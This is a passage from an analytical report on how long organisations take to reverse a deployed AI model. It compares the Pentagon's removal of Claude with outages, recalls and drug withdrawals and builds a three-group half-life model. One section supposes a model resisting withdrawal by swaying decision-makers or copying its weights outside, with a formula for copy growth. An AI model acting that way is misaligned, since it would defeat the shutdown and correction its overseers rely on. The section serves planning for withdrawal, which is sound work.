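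The number of users doesn't explain the differences, since StateChat had thousands and changed models faster than NASA could find a replacement for two small chatbots. Palantir's software wasn't the obstacle either, because StateChat uses it too. The State Department had built StateChat to work with several models, and a source there told FedScoop that the order had proved this choice right. The drawback of the quick switch was that the replacement, GPT-4.1, was already an old model.

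The switch was easy for Treasury's engineers for a different reason. A programmer who changes coding assistants keeps the code and can see fairly soon whether the new assistant's work runs. A Maven workflow that ranks intelligence reports may run without errors on a new model but rank the reports less well, so somebody has to compare the results. The word "easily" came from a Treasury spokesman a few days after the president demanded the change, when there had been little time for problems to appear.

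Health and Human Services could switch off staff access to Claude faster than it could reverse the deployment. It disabled access immediately, but told its divisions to map which applications depended on Claude and to plan alternatives without changing anything yet. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a longer chain of suppliers, because its cybersecurity centre used a product from Andesite AI that reached Claude through Amazon's cloud.

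Michael drew the same lesson as the State Department, telling reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. According to Sankar, people who build AI applications for the Pentagon now choose among several models, which should make the next removal quicker as long as they keep their prompts and tests working on more than one.

### How much of the delay was technical

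Some staff didn't want to switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. This delay makes 220 days too high an estimate for the technical work. It also added to that work, because each new workflow had to be moved too. One official said other staff complied because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

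Others expected the ban to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping for a settlement within the six months. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or to stop using Anthropic in a way that would let them return quickly. This waiting is another reason the 220 days is too high. The expectation may have proved right for civilian agencies, though later than the official hoped. On 27 October Anthropic announced a discount agreement covering federal agencies, and it claims that use by civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

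The lawsuits lengthened the 220 days by giving people another reason to wait, since a judge could have ordered the Pentagon to undo the removal. Michael was already claiming 90 per cent in late August, so any delay from the litigation must have come mostly before then, and the rulings of August and September can't have held up much.

Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force took 49 days after the second memo to issue an order of less than a page. The March memo had given contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*), but the Air Force's research laboratory sent its formal notice on 9 July, though some contractors had apparently heard earlier. None of this was engineering work, so 220 days is too high as a technical estimate. But a planner shouldn't subtract all of this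 time, because any large organisation has to tell its departments and suppliers what to do. The deadline may also have stretched the work. Officials had until 29 September, so finishing in early October is weak evidence that they couldn't have finished in June.

The war probably lengthened the process overall, although it also gave officials a strong reason to approve replacements quickly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the order. Commanders were using Claude in those operations and could not pause them to test a new model. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Hospitals and power companies couldn't stop work during a change of model either, so some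 of this delay would recur elsewhere.

Several circumstances made the removal faster than another organisation could expect. The Pentagon had orders from the president and contracts with rival suppliers. Anthropic kept Claude running, so the old and new models could be used side by side. Staff had built a lot on Claude, but in March Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an autonomous agent, with no connection to weapons. An organisation that had let a model run its systems would have more to rebuild.

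Maven provides the closest available estimate of how long the technical work took. Michael said on 10 September that all of Maven had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, Maven was finished by about day 133, and Stanley's forecast implies that the move started no earlier than about day 49. The rebuilding would then have taken 12 weeks at most. The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven and still in use at the end of September, which would put the finish after day 210. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved Maven's main workflows by July and left Claude available to users who still chose it, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the dates that would show whether this happened.

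## What the cases share and which factors lengthen reversal

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, while Treasury's engineers replaced it in days under the same order. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from how the two organisations used it and what they had to do to replace it. The other cases are similar in that suppliers mostly act within hours or days, but their users need anywhere from a couple of hours to several years.

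In the table below, times are measured from the decision to reverse or, if nobody recorded when that was, from the nearest known event, such as the start of an outage. A record is censored if counting stopped before every dependent had recovered.

| Case | Switch-off or root repair | Most dependents recovered | Tail at last count | Main cause of delay | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | 97% of all sensors online in under 6 days | About 1% offline after 11 days | Repairs in person | Censored |
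| Google Cloud | 40 minutes | 2 hours (every region but one) | No Google product after 7.5 hours | Overload on restart | Complete for Google, not for customers |
| AWS | 2.6 hours | 14 hours (virtual servers) | No AWS product after 28 hours | Backlogs | Complete for AWS, not for customers |
| Log4j | Never: developers can still download old versions | Unknown | 13% of downloads vulnerable after four years | Nobody had a list of copies | Censored |
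| Ordinary American car recalls | At once, for new cars | 60% repaired about 15 months after a repair is available | About 40% unrepaired | Owners don't come in | Censored |
| Takata airbags, United States | Gradual | 61% repaired five years after NHTSA took over the scheduling | 17 million inflators unrepaired | Parts shortages and wrong addresses | Censored |
| Tesla, over the air | Not recorded | 98.6% updated within two years | 1.4% not updated | Unknown | Censored |
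| Rofecoxib | Same day | A few months at most (inferred) | Unknown | Tablets already at home | No direct count |
| Valsartan, Germany | 5 months, in stages | About a year, until prescriptions settled | Unknown | More drugs proved contaminated | Prescriptions only |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 1 to 2 days | At the same time | None | A cautious rollback | Complete |
| Claude Fable 5 | Under 5 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Programs still requested the model | No count |
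| Retired AI models in Kim's sample | On the announced date | 55% of late moves within three months | Abandoned projects not counted | Developers acted late | Censored |
| Pentagon and Claude | None: Anthropic kept serving it | About 90% after 195 days | Contractors not counted after 220 days | Rebuilding, approvals and reluctance | Censored |

Only the Google and AWS rows are fully comparable, because both companies timed their own products from the start of the outage. Tesla's 98.6 per cent should be compared with Ford's 39.2 per cent, not the 60 per cent for ordinary recalls, because NHTSA took the Tesla and Ford figures at the eighth quarterly report and the ordinary-recall figure at the fifth. CrowdStrike's 97 per cent includes computers that never crashed, and the Log4j figure counts downloads, not systems.

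The Pentagon may not have finished removing Claude. On 20 November 2026, a CNBC interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, whether it was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities", for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses, although the department had announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

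Despite these flaws, the table shows that recovery times differed far more than the times suppliers took to stop a fault centrally. Among suppliers that could do so, the slowest, OpenAI, took at most 72 times as long as the fastest, Google. The time until most dependents had recovered ranged from 2 hours for Google's regions to 15 months for 60 per cent of recalled cars, more than 5,000 times as long. Switch-off took long only when the supplier could not or did not stop the product at once. For example, German companies needed five months to recall their valsartan because tests kept finding more contaminated tablets.

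### Which dependents recover faster

A car recall and a server outage differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference made one take longer to reverse. Comparing two users of the same product with the same fault is more informative, though the users may still differ in several ways.

#### Remote repair

The factor with the best evidence is whether the repair can be done remotely. All the computers that received CrowdStrike's faulty file needed the same correction, but those that could download it recovered much sooner than those that somebody had to repair in person.

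Tesla's recalls also fit this pattern, since the completion rate was nearly 14 percentage points higher for its over-the-air recalls than for its others. Although these recalls share a maker, they address different faults, and the gap reflects several advantages of over-the-air repairs, including freedom from parts shortages.

Remote repair doesn't guarantee a fast recovery. AWS controlled all its servers and still needed 26 hours to recover after fixing the root cause. Most projects in Kim's sample needed only a small edit, but someone had to decide to make it, and the median move came 39 days after shutdown.

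#### Willingness

The Takata airbag recalls are a good test of how owners' willingness to get repairs affects completion, because owners in different countries had the same inflators. Australia refused to register unrepaired cars and reached 99.9 per cent completion, compared with about 61 per cent in the United States by January 2021. Compulsion doesn't explain the whole gap, because American makers were short of parts for years. Convenience also matters: in one American maker's trials, home visits made repair easier and raised completion.

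Pentagon staff had their own reason to delay. An IT contractor told Reuters, in a report carried by WDEZ, that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

An organisation's reluctance to switch can also be mistaken for the lack of a substitute. The Department of Health and Human Services cut off its staff's access to Claude within days of Trump's order. In October it announced that it would buy Claude without a competition, saying that no other product could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. Yet the FDA, part of the same department, had begun moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini earlier in the year. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, suspected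 that the department wanted to avoid the trouble of switching. That seems likely for chat, drafting and summarising, but the department's notice also mentioned data-analysis workflows and administrative controls, which may be harder to move.

Delta is the main evidence that willingness alone does not determine how long reversal takes. The airline was losing about $500 million and wanted to recover as fast as it could, but it still took days longer than its competitors.

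#### Finding the product

Old cars are harder to trace than new ones, and a smaller share of them get repaired. The National Law Review gives recall completion rates of 80 per cent for vehicles under three years old and 59 per cent for older ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, gives 83 per cent for newer vehicles and 44 per cent for those aged 5 to 10 years. NHTSA's figures show a similar decline, but all three sets probably rely on the same reports from carmakers, so they aren't independent evidence.

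This comparison has two weaknesses. NHTSA groups recalls by the age of their oldest vehicle, so the comparison is mostly between different recalls with different faults. Also, owners of older cars are harder to find and less likely to use a dealer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tracing owners from the effect of their willingness to bring the car in.

The Takata recall is a better test because carmakers that thoroughly updated their address lists repaired a larger share of the inflators. Organisations that knew where they used Log4j also responded best. Both groups may have been more diligent in general, which could explain their results, so the evidence is moderate.

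Rofecoxib is an exception, because Merck could end its use without a list of patients. Products that wear out or run out don't need much tracing, but a copy of Log4j can run for decades.

#### What users have built around the product

Delta and United both recovered from CrowdStrike's faulty file, and this table shows the share of flights each airline cancelled.

| Day in July 2024 | Delta | United |
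|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 | 39% | 22% |
| Sunday 21 | 36% | Just under 6% |
| Monday 22, mid-morning | About 20% | 0% |

Friday's figures come from One Mile at Time's *Delta Has Operational Meltdown, Thousands Of Flights Cancelled* (2024). Delta's rate for Sunday comes from CIO Dive, and United's comes from The Dallas Morning News (2024). Monday's figures come from Axios' *Delta struggles to recover after industrywide airline meltdown* (2024), which also reports that American had cancelled only 1 per cent of its flights. Friday's percentages and flight counts imply that each airline had scheduled about 3,100 flights, so size doesn't explain the difference.

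Delta had a worse start, which makes the comparison less clean. But if it had then recovered at United's pace, it would have cancelled about

6 × 39/22 ≈ 11 per cent

of its flights on Sunday, not 36 per cent. The rest of the gap developed after the crash, and Delta's crew-tracking system is the likeliest reason. Southwest's breakdown in December 2022 supports this, since KTVZ's *Delta is finally emerging from chaos* blames it on outdated scheduling technology. Still, a bigger initial shock can overload a scheduling system that would have coped with a smaller one, so Delta's bad Friday may have contributed more than this calculation suggests.

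Together, the Treasury and Maven cases seem to show that reversal takes longer when workflows depend on the model being removed. Treasury's engineers could keep the code they had written with Claude, whereas Palantir had to adapt the workflows in Maven, its intelligence platform for the Pentagon, to a new model. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, concluded that such systems are "not just plug and play" (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

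But the two also had different deadlines. Trump's order, quoted in Fortune (2026), allowed six months only for agencies "like the Department of War". Maven also ran on classified networks and supported a war. Any of these differences could have slowed it.

The Marine Corps provides a comparison within Maven. On 20 March, 21 days after the order, Colonel Arlon Smith said the Marines would not use Claude as part of Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). If they had been relying on it, their part of the platform moved off Claude much faster than the rest. This is weak evidence, because Smith may only have meant that they would not start using it.

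There is moderate evidence that reversal takes longer when users have built more around a product. The Delta and Maven cases both fit this pattern, but the cases in each pair also differ in other ways.

#### Substitutes and approval

The civilian agencies are a fair test of whether a ready substitute helps, because they were replacing the same model under the same order. The State Department, whose chatbot already worked with several models, chose a replacement sooner than NASA, which had no clear alternative. The Secret Service used Claude to generate code through an application that offered a list of models, and its chief information officer told FedScoop that the models were "easy to change out". The advantage may come partly from staff being less likely to build everything around one model when a system has several.

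A substitute must also be sound, unlike the contaminated losartan that some valsartan patients switched to, and available in large enough amounts.

Of the factors that might lengthen reversal, recertification has the weakest evidence. Only the Pentagon case involved much of it, and the whole removal took less time than one contractor had predicted for recertification alone. Approval could still plausibly cause delay. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". But approval delays a reversal only if no approved substitute exists. German doctors could prescribe candesartan at once because regulators had approved it long before the valsartan recall.

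#### The number of parties

The evidence is mixed on whether having more parties involved lengthens reversal. According to The National Law Review, completion rates for recalls of more than 100,000 vehicles are often about 5 to 10 per cent lower than for smaller ones. It suggests that many owners in a large recall have never experienced the defect and see no need for a repair. However, NHTSA found other factors more useful for predicting completion.

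It matters more whether the parties can act at the same time. Suppose firms leave a product independently, with a half-life of 10 days. T50 is 10 days and T99 is 66 days, whether the product has a thousand users or a million. Only the very end depends on the number of firms *n*. The expected number still unreversed falls to one after

10 × log₂ *n*

days, which is about 100 days for a thousand firms and 200 for a million. When each firm has to wait for the one before it, as with the chains of packages that contained Log4j, every extra firm adds its own delay. So the length of the chain probably matters more than the number of users, though no case here measured this directly.

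### Factors that occur together

The next table covers nine of the cases and shows which of these factors were present in each. The ratings are judgements based on the earlier accounts, and "some" means that a factor applied only partly or only to some users.

| Case | Many parties | No remote repair | Users hard to find | No ready substitute | Much built on top | Approval needed | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
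| CrowdStrike | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some | No | No |
| Google Cloud and AWS | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Log4j | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Some |
| Ordinary car recalls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No | No | Yes |
| Tesla, over the air | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rofecoxib | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Valsartan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
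| Pentagon and Claude | Yes | No | Some | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns match in every row except the Pentagon's. A supplier that can't repair a product remotely usually has to rely on the product's many owners to act, so we can't tell from these cases how much each factor contributes. The third factor tends to occur alongside the first two, because a supplier often loses track of a product after handing it over.

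Regression, the usual way to estimate each factor's effect while holding the others constant, can't separate these effects here. Only the Pentagon case involved many parties but didn't need in-person repairs, and it was also the only case that needed formal approval. We therefore can't tell whether a slow reversal there came from the number of parties or from the approvals.

Combining the factors that always occur together would not rescue the method. If a regression has *k* separate effects and *n* cases, it will on average appear to explain a share

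*k* / (*n* − 1)

of the variation even in random numbers. Nine cases can distinguish at most six effects in this table, so a regression would seem to explain about 6/8, or 75 per cent, of reversal times that somebody had drawn from a hat.

### Why famous cases mislead

More cases would help only if they were typical, and famous ones usually aren't, because people outside a company rarely hear about quick reversals. Suppose companies reverse 1,000 deployments in a year, of which 990 take an hour and 10 take a month. If journalists report all the slow reversals but only 1 per cent of the quick ones, readers will hear of about 20, half of which took a month, although the true share is 1 per cent.

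This also distorts the search for causes. Every slow case in the tables has at least one factor that could explain it, but the same factors may be common among quick reversals that nobody reported. For example, AWS's backlogs lasted for hours because so many services depended on one database, but engineers may have rolled back dozens of earlier changes to equally important systems without any backlog.

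A collection of famous cases can understate how much a product's size delays its withdrawal. Withdrawing a product with millions of users will make the news however well it goes, while a small withdrawal will do so only if it goes badly. The small withdrawals in the collection are therefore slower than most small withdrawals.

Other omissions make reversals look faster than they are. If nobody notices that a model has become slightly worse at assessing loans, nobody reverses it, and the case never enters the record. Organisations that quietly keep a withdrawn product are also missing from most counts. It is hard to say whether these omissions outweigh the missing quick cases.

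Car recalls are least affected by this problem because American makers must report on all of them, including the unremarkable ones. NHTSA has published 73,643 quarterly reports on 11,578 recalls, which is enough to study how age or a wait for parts affects completion. But these reports can't show how long recertification takes or how much a firm has to rebuild when it loses an AI model.

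## Estimating the time for a widely integrated AI deployment

No single precedent matches a hosted AI model that thousands of organisations have built into their work. A planner can still make a rough estimate by sorting those organisations into groups, assuming a plausible pace of recovery for each group, and adding up the results. The estimate depends heavily on guesses, but the planner can vary each guess to see which ones change the result most.

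### A model with three groups

Suppose 10,000 organisations rely on a model, its supplier switches it off without notice, and a sound substitute has enough capacity for all of them. The shares and half-lives in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Group | Share | Half-life | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily changed connections | 70% | 3 days | A shop whose chatbot can use another model after a change of settings |
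| Custom workflows | 25% | 45 days | An insurer that has spent a year adapting its claims process to the model |
| Recertification needed | 5% | 220 days | A hospital or defence agency that may use only approved systems |

As with the Log4j repairs, a half-life is the time in which half of the remaining organisations in a group recover. After *t* days, the share of all organisations still unreversed is

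0.70 × 2^(−t/3) + 0.25 × 2^(−t/45) + 0.05 × 2^(−t/220).

Multiplying by 10,000 gives the number of organisations still waiting.

| Day | Easily changed connections | Custom workflows | Recertification needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 2,205 | 2,315 | 492 | 5,012 |
| 30 | 7 | 1,575 | 455 | 2,037 |
| 90 | 0 | 625 | 377 | 1,002 |
| 365 | 0 | 9 | 158 | 167 |
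| 514 | 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 |

T50 is therefore about 5 days, T90 about 90 days and T99 about 514 days, or 17 months. In the second week, a journalist could accurately report that most customers had recovered, even though nearly all the organisations that need recertification would still be waiting.

Because the supplier hosts the model, shutting it down cuts off all 10,000 organisations at once. The curve shows how many of them have work that has not yet recovered. If the supplier kept the model running while organisations moved off it, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, the same curve would show how many were still exposed to the fault.

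The average wait is 35 days, calculated by multiplying each group's share by its half-life, adding the results and dividing by ln 2. Organisations that need recertification are 5 per cent of the total but account for 45 per cent of the total waiting time. Those with custom workflows account for another 46 per cent.

### How the estimate responds to each assumption

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All times are in days.

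| Change | T50 | T90 | T99 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 90 | 514 | 35 |
| Easily changed connections have a half-life of 1 day | 2 | 90 | 514 | 33 |
| Easily changed connections have a half-life of 39 days | 43 | 154 | 516 | 71 |
| Custom workflows have a half-life of 22.5 days | 5 | 48 | 511 | 27 |
| Recertification has a half-life of 110 days | 5 | 82 | 300 | 27 |
| Half of the organisations that need recertification move to the fastest group | 5 | 74 | 338 | 27 |
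| Twice as many organisations need recertification, and fewer have easily changed connections | 6 | 130 | 731 | 51 |
| Recertification takes every organisation exactly 220 days | 5 | 104 | 220 | 30 |

Making the fastest group faster would not shorten T90 or T99, because nearly all of its organisations already recover by day 30. T99 depends mostly on recertification. If half of the organisations that need recertification already had an approved substitute and could switch as easily as the shop, T99 would fall from 514 days to 338, even though only 250 of the 10,000 organisations would be different.

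The average wait is also a sensible target. Halving the half-life of custom workflows shortens the average wait as much as halving the half-life of recertification does, though it barely affects T99. A supplier that wants to limit the total lost work should therefore help the insurer as well as the hospital.

The last row shows that the 514 days come partly from the shape of the curve. With a half-life of 220 days, a quarter of the organisations that need recertification take more than 440 days. If they all took exactly 220 days, T99 would be 220 days. Real approvals probably fall between these two patterns. Few organisations could finish in the first weeks, because an approval has a minimum length, but some would take far longer than others.

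### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The shares are pure guesses. No supplier appears to have published how many of its customers have custom workflows or need formal approval, and none of the precedents helps estimate these numbers.

Treasury's engineers moved off Claude within days, which is some evidence for the 3 days. But in Kim's sample, where most of the edits were also tiny, the median move came 39 days after shutdown. If customers with easily changed connections were that slow, T50 would be 43 days, not 5. How closely somebody is watching the application probably matters more than how hard it is to change, since a business that loses its chatbot will notice within the hour, but a hobbyist might not notice for months.

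The 45-day figure is a guess that falls between two cases. Tursio needed a couple of weeks for its later model changes, and Palantir, by one account, needed at most 12 weeks for Maven.

The 220-day figure comes from a single case, the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Using it as a half-life assumes that the Pentagon was typical, with half of similar organisations taking longer. The true half-life could be shorter or longer, because the Pentagon had both unusual delays and unusual advantages.

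The formula also treats each organisation as independent. In practice, a hospital may be unable to apply for approval until the firm that supplies its note-taking program has rebuilt its own workflows. If the supplier takes 45 days and the approval takes 220, the hospital waits 265 days. Such dependencies make the three-group estimate too short, as does any shortage of capacity in the substitute.

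### When the work goes back to people

There may be no substitute model. Rival models may share the fault, as some losartan shared valsartan's contamination, or a government may withdraw every model of the same kind. People then have to do the work themselves, and they may have lost some of the skill.

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

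| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

Critics doubt that lost skill was the cause. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also questioned whether a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might just have changed their habits. A physician told The Hospitalist that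 his own detection rate could vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small dataset. Chance is a better explanation for a change in one doctor's rate than for a drop across all 19.

Another reason for doubt is the doctors' detection rate when they used AI. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the colonoscopies they did with AI in the later period, which was lower than their earlier rate without AI. If the software was helping, lost skill alone can't easily explain the lower rate, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

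A newer Norwegian trial is closer to a withdrawal, because the doctors stopped using the software altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

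| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group after the software was gone. They suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI for their other patients. But their results don't rule out a real decline. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the experienced doctors' rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The software also hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

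The two studies suggest that doctors who keep doing the task themselves are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill. Neither study covers workers who have handed a task over completely. An accountant who has spent three years only approving an AI's work might need much longer to regain the skill, and someone who joined the firm in that time may never have done the work themselves.

The number of workers could be a bigger problem than their skill. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a day with a model and ten staff. Without the model, each person can handle 25 a day, so the staff can process only a quarter of the claims, and the insurer needs 30 more people to keep up. If it can recruit and train three a month, that takes ten months, and unpaid claims pile up throughout.

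Some organisations might not recover without a model. If they make up 3 per cent of the total, the curve levels off at 3 per cent, and T99 is undefined until somebody builds a safe replacement. The lack of a substitute therefore lengthens the estimate more than any change in the sensitivity table.

### Models with public weights

If the developer has published a model's weights, no one can switch it off completely. The developer can take down its own download page, but other people's copies keep working, and anyone who has one can share it again.

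A user with a downloaded copy of the model can keep working while testing a replacement. If the model is merely defective, this helps the user avoid an interruption, as valsartan patients did by continuing to take their tablets. But a dangerous model also stays in use this way, and the people most likely to keep it include those who want it for harmful purposes.

The vulnerable share of Log4j downloads fell with a half-life of roughly 1.8 years, which gives a rough idea of how long careless use might last. If 10 per cent of organisations run their own copy of the AI model and stop using it at that pace, while the others divide into the three groups as before, T99 is about six years. Even this could be too short, since download figures miss copies already downloaded. Public weights therefore make T99 much longer, and no half-life applies to people who deliberately keep the model.

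### Actions that outlast the model

An AI agent can send emails or change records by itself, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. Switching the model off does not undo the agent's actions. An agent may also stop partway through a task, for example after cancelling a customer's old booking but before making the new one.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how reversible their results are. They put 115 tools, about 21 per cent, in the least reversible class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. The labels are AI-assisted drafts. When Sufi reviewed ratings for 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 67 moved to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. The draft labels may therefore overstate how reversible the tools' results are. The count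 also gives every tool equal weight, though agents may use some far more than others.

Even reversible actions can be awkward to undo. In experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, and sometimes had another writer change it too, before trying to recover the original. Restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased any work by the other writer. Merging the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Some actions can't be reversed from a backup at all, such as sending a message that an outsider has already read.

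A firm may also have to repair some of the harm before it can work again. Suppose an agent with an unnoticed fault has updated 200 customer records a day for 60 days. The firm has 12,000 records to check, which takes 30 days if staff can check 400 a day. A new model can be ready on the first day and still be of little use until they finish. Each day that an agent's fault goes unnoticed therefore adds to the repair work.

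In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose tools that can void or undo an agent's actions, and identifiers that connect each action to a particular agent. A firm can benefit from its own rollback tools even if few others adopt them. These tools would shorten the clean-up for internal changes such as pay updates, but they couldn't recover information that an agent had already disclosed. Overall, agents lengthen the estimate, mostly for organisations whose agents had permission to change important records.

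### Products that resist removal

Cars, tablets and faulty files don't resist removal or make new copies of themselves. If an AI model could do either, estimates based on these precedents would be too short. This objection is serious because we can't use these cases to estimate how much longer removal would take.

A model's resistance to being withdrawn is less of a problem while it stays on computers that its supplier or a cloud company controls, because they can stop it without its cooperation. Resistance would matter more if the model influenced the people deciding whether to withdraw it, or if it had been given control of the systems needed to replace it. Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o even though nobody has shown that the model tried to get them to, and a model that did try might win more support.

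A model that copied its weights to outside computers would turn a hosted deployment into something like a public-weights one, with the added problem that the number of copies could grow. If copies double every *d* days, and defenders find and remove half of those present every *h* days, the number of copies after *t* days is the starting number times

2^(t/d − t/h).

The number of copies falls only if the removal half-life, *h*, is shorter than the time copies take to double without removals, *d*. If *d* is 10 days and *h* is 20 days, there are eight times as many copies after 60 days. If *h* is 5 days instead, the number halves every 10 days. Resistance can only lengthen the estimate, and successful self-copying could make it meaningless. Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine, would be a better reference class for a self-copying AI than car recalls.

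### AI help with the migration

AI could also speed up the move to a substitute. In May 2026 it greatly sped up a different kind of migration, the rewriting of Bun, an Anthropic-owned program that runs JavaScript code. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's ordinary prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

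The copies of Claude could work so quickly partly because Bun had an automatic test suite with more than a million checks that worked on either version. After the new version passed every test, Sumner and his colleagues still found and fixed 19 new faults. Sumner merged the code into the main version on 14 May but wasn't yet confident enough to release it. Anthropic started using it in its programming tool Claude Code in June, and Willison found signs of it in his own copy. According to Bun (2026), the stable release came on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. That release also included many new features, so testing the translation can't account for the whole delay.

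Few organisations have tests as good as Bun's for their AI workflows. A test can check whether a program returns the right number, but a person has to judge whether a new model ranks intelligence reports as well as the old one. AI may write the new connections in an afternoon, but the insurer may still need weeks to compare the two models. If AI nevertheless halved the half-life of custom workflows, T90 would fall from 90 days to 48, but T99 would hardly change because recertification would take just as long.

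This help is also unavailable if the withdrawn model was supposed to do the work. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended a month after he finished. A customer who started a similar project on the day Fable 5 came out would have lost the model after three days. Organisations that plan to use AI for an emergency migration therefore need access to a second model that is unlikely to have the same faults.

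### Faster approvals in an emergency

The Pentagon's removal of Claude suggests that officials can approve a replacement faster when they have to. If the half-life of recertification fell by half in an emergency, to 110 days, T99 would fall to about 300 days.

This objection is probably right about the direction, but 500 organisations can't all get the priority the Pentagon had. If regulators could approve ten organisations a week, the last of the 500 would wait 50 weeks, even if every application were perfect. Regulators could avoid this queue by approving one substitute for a whole type of use, such as summarising medical notes. A hurried approval could also miss a fault in the replacement, and then every organisation using it would have to switch again.

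### What a developer could measure before release

A developer could replace some of these guesses with measurements. A new model has no dependents before its release, but many of its future customers already use the developer's earlier model, and the developer could run a timed withdrawal drill with them:

1. The developer chooses customers at random from each of the three groups and agrees on a month for the drill without naming the day.
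2. On the day, the developer makes requests from a test copy of each customer's product fail.
3. Each customer moves the test copy to its substitute and checks it on a set of real tasks chosen beforehand.
4. The developer records when each product passes the checks, and which customers have not finished when the drill ends.

A test copy protects the customer's users, but it doesn't test whether the substitute has enough capacity for everyone. The drill would also look better than a real withdrawal if poorly prepared customers declined to take part, so the developer should publish how many refused.

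A small drill can't measure the tail. If 60 randomly chosen customers all recover within a week, the true share that would fail to do so could still be almost 5 per cent, because

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

which means that a 5 per cent failure rate would produce no failures in about one drill out of 22. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 customers. The developer can learn more from a small drill by including extra customers from the recertification group, then weighting the results by each group's true share.

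A drill that lasts a few days is too short to measure how long recertification takes. The developer could instead ask customers whether they already have an approved substitute and how long their last approval took. It could also count the customers that have fine-tuned the model, and message every customer's emergency contact to see how many reply within a day. Cloud companies and other resellers would have to run the same test for customers the developer can't identify.

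Routine retirements are an easier source of data. When a developer retires a model, its servers already record which customers are still sending requests to the old name and when each one switches to another of the developer's models. After every retirement, the developer could publish a curve showing the share of customers yet to switch over time, though it wouldn't distinguish customers who left for a rival from those who stopped without a replacement. One such curve would give a better estimate of the first group's half-life than the 3 days assumed here.

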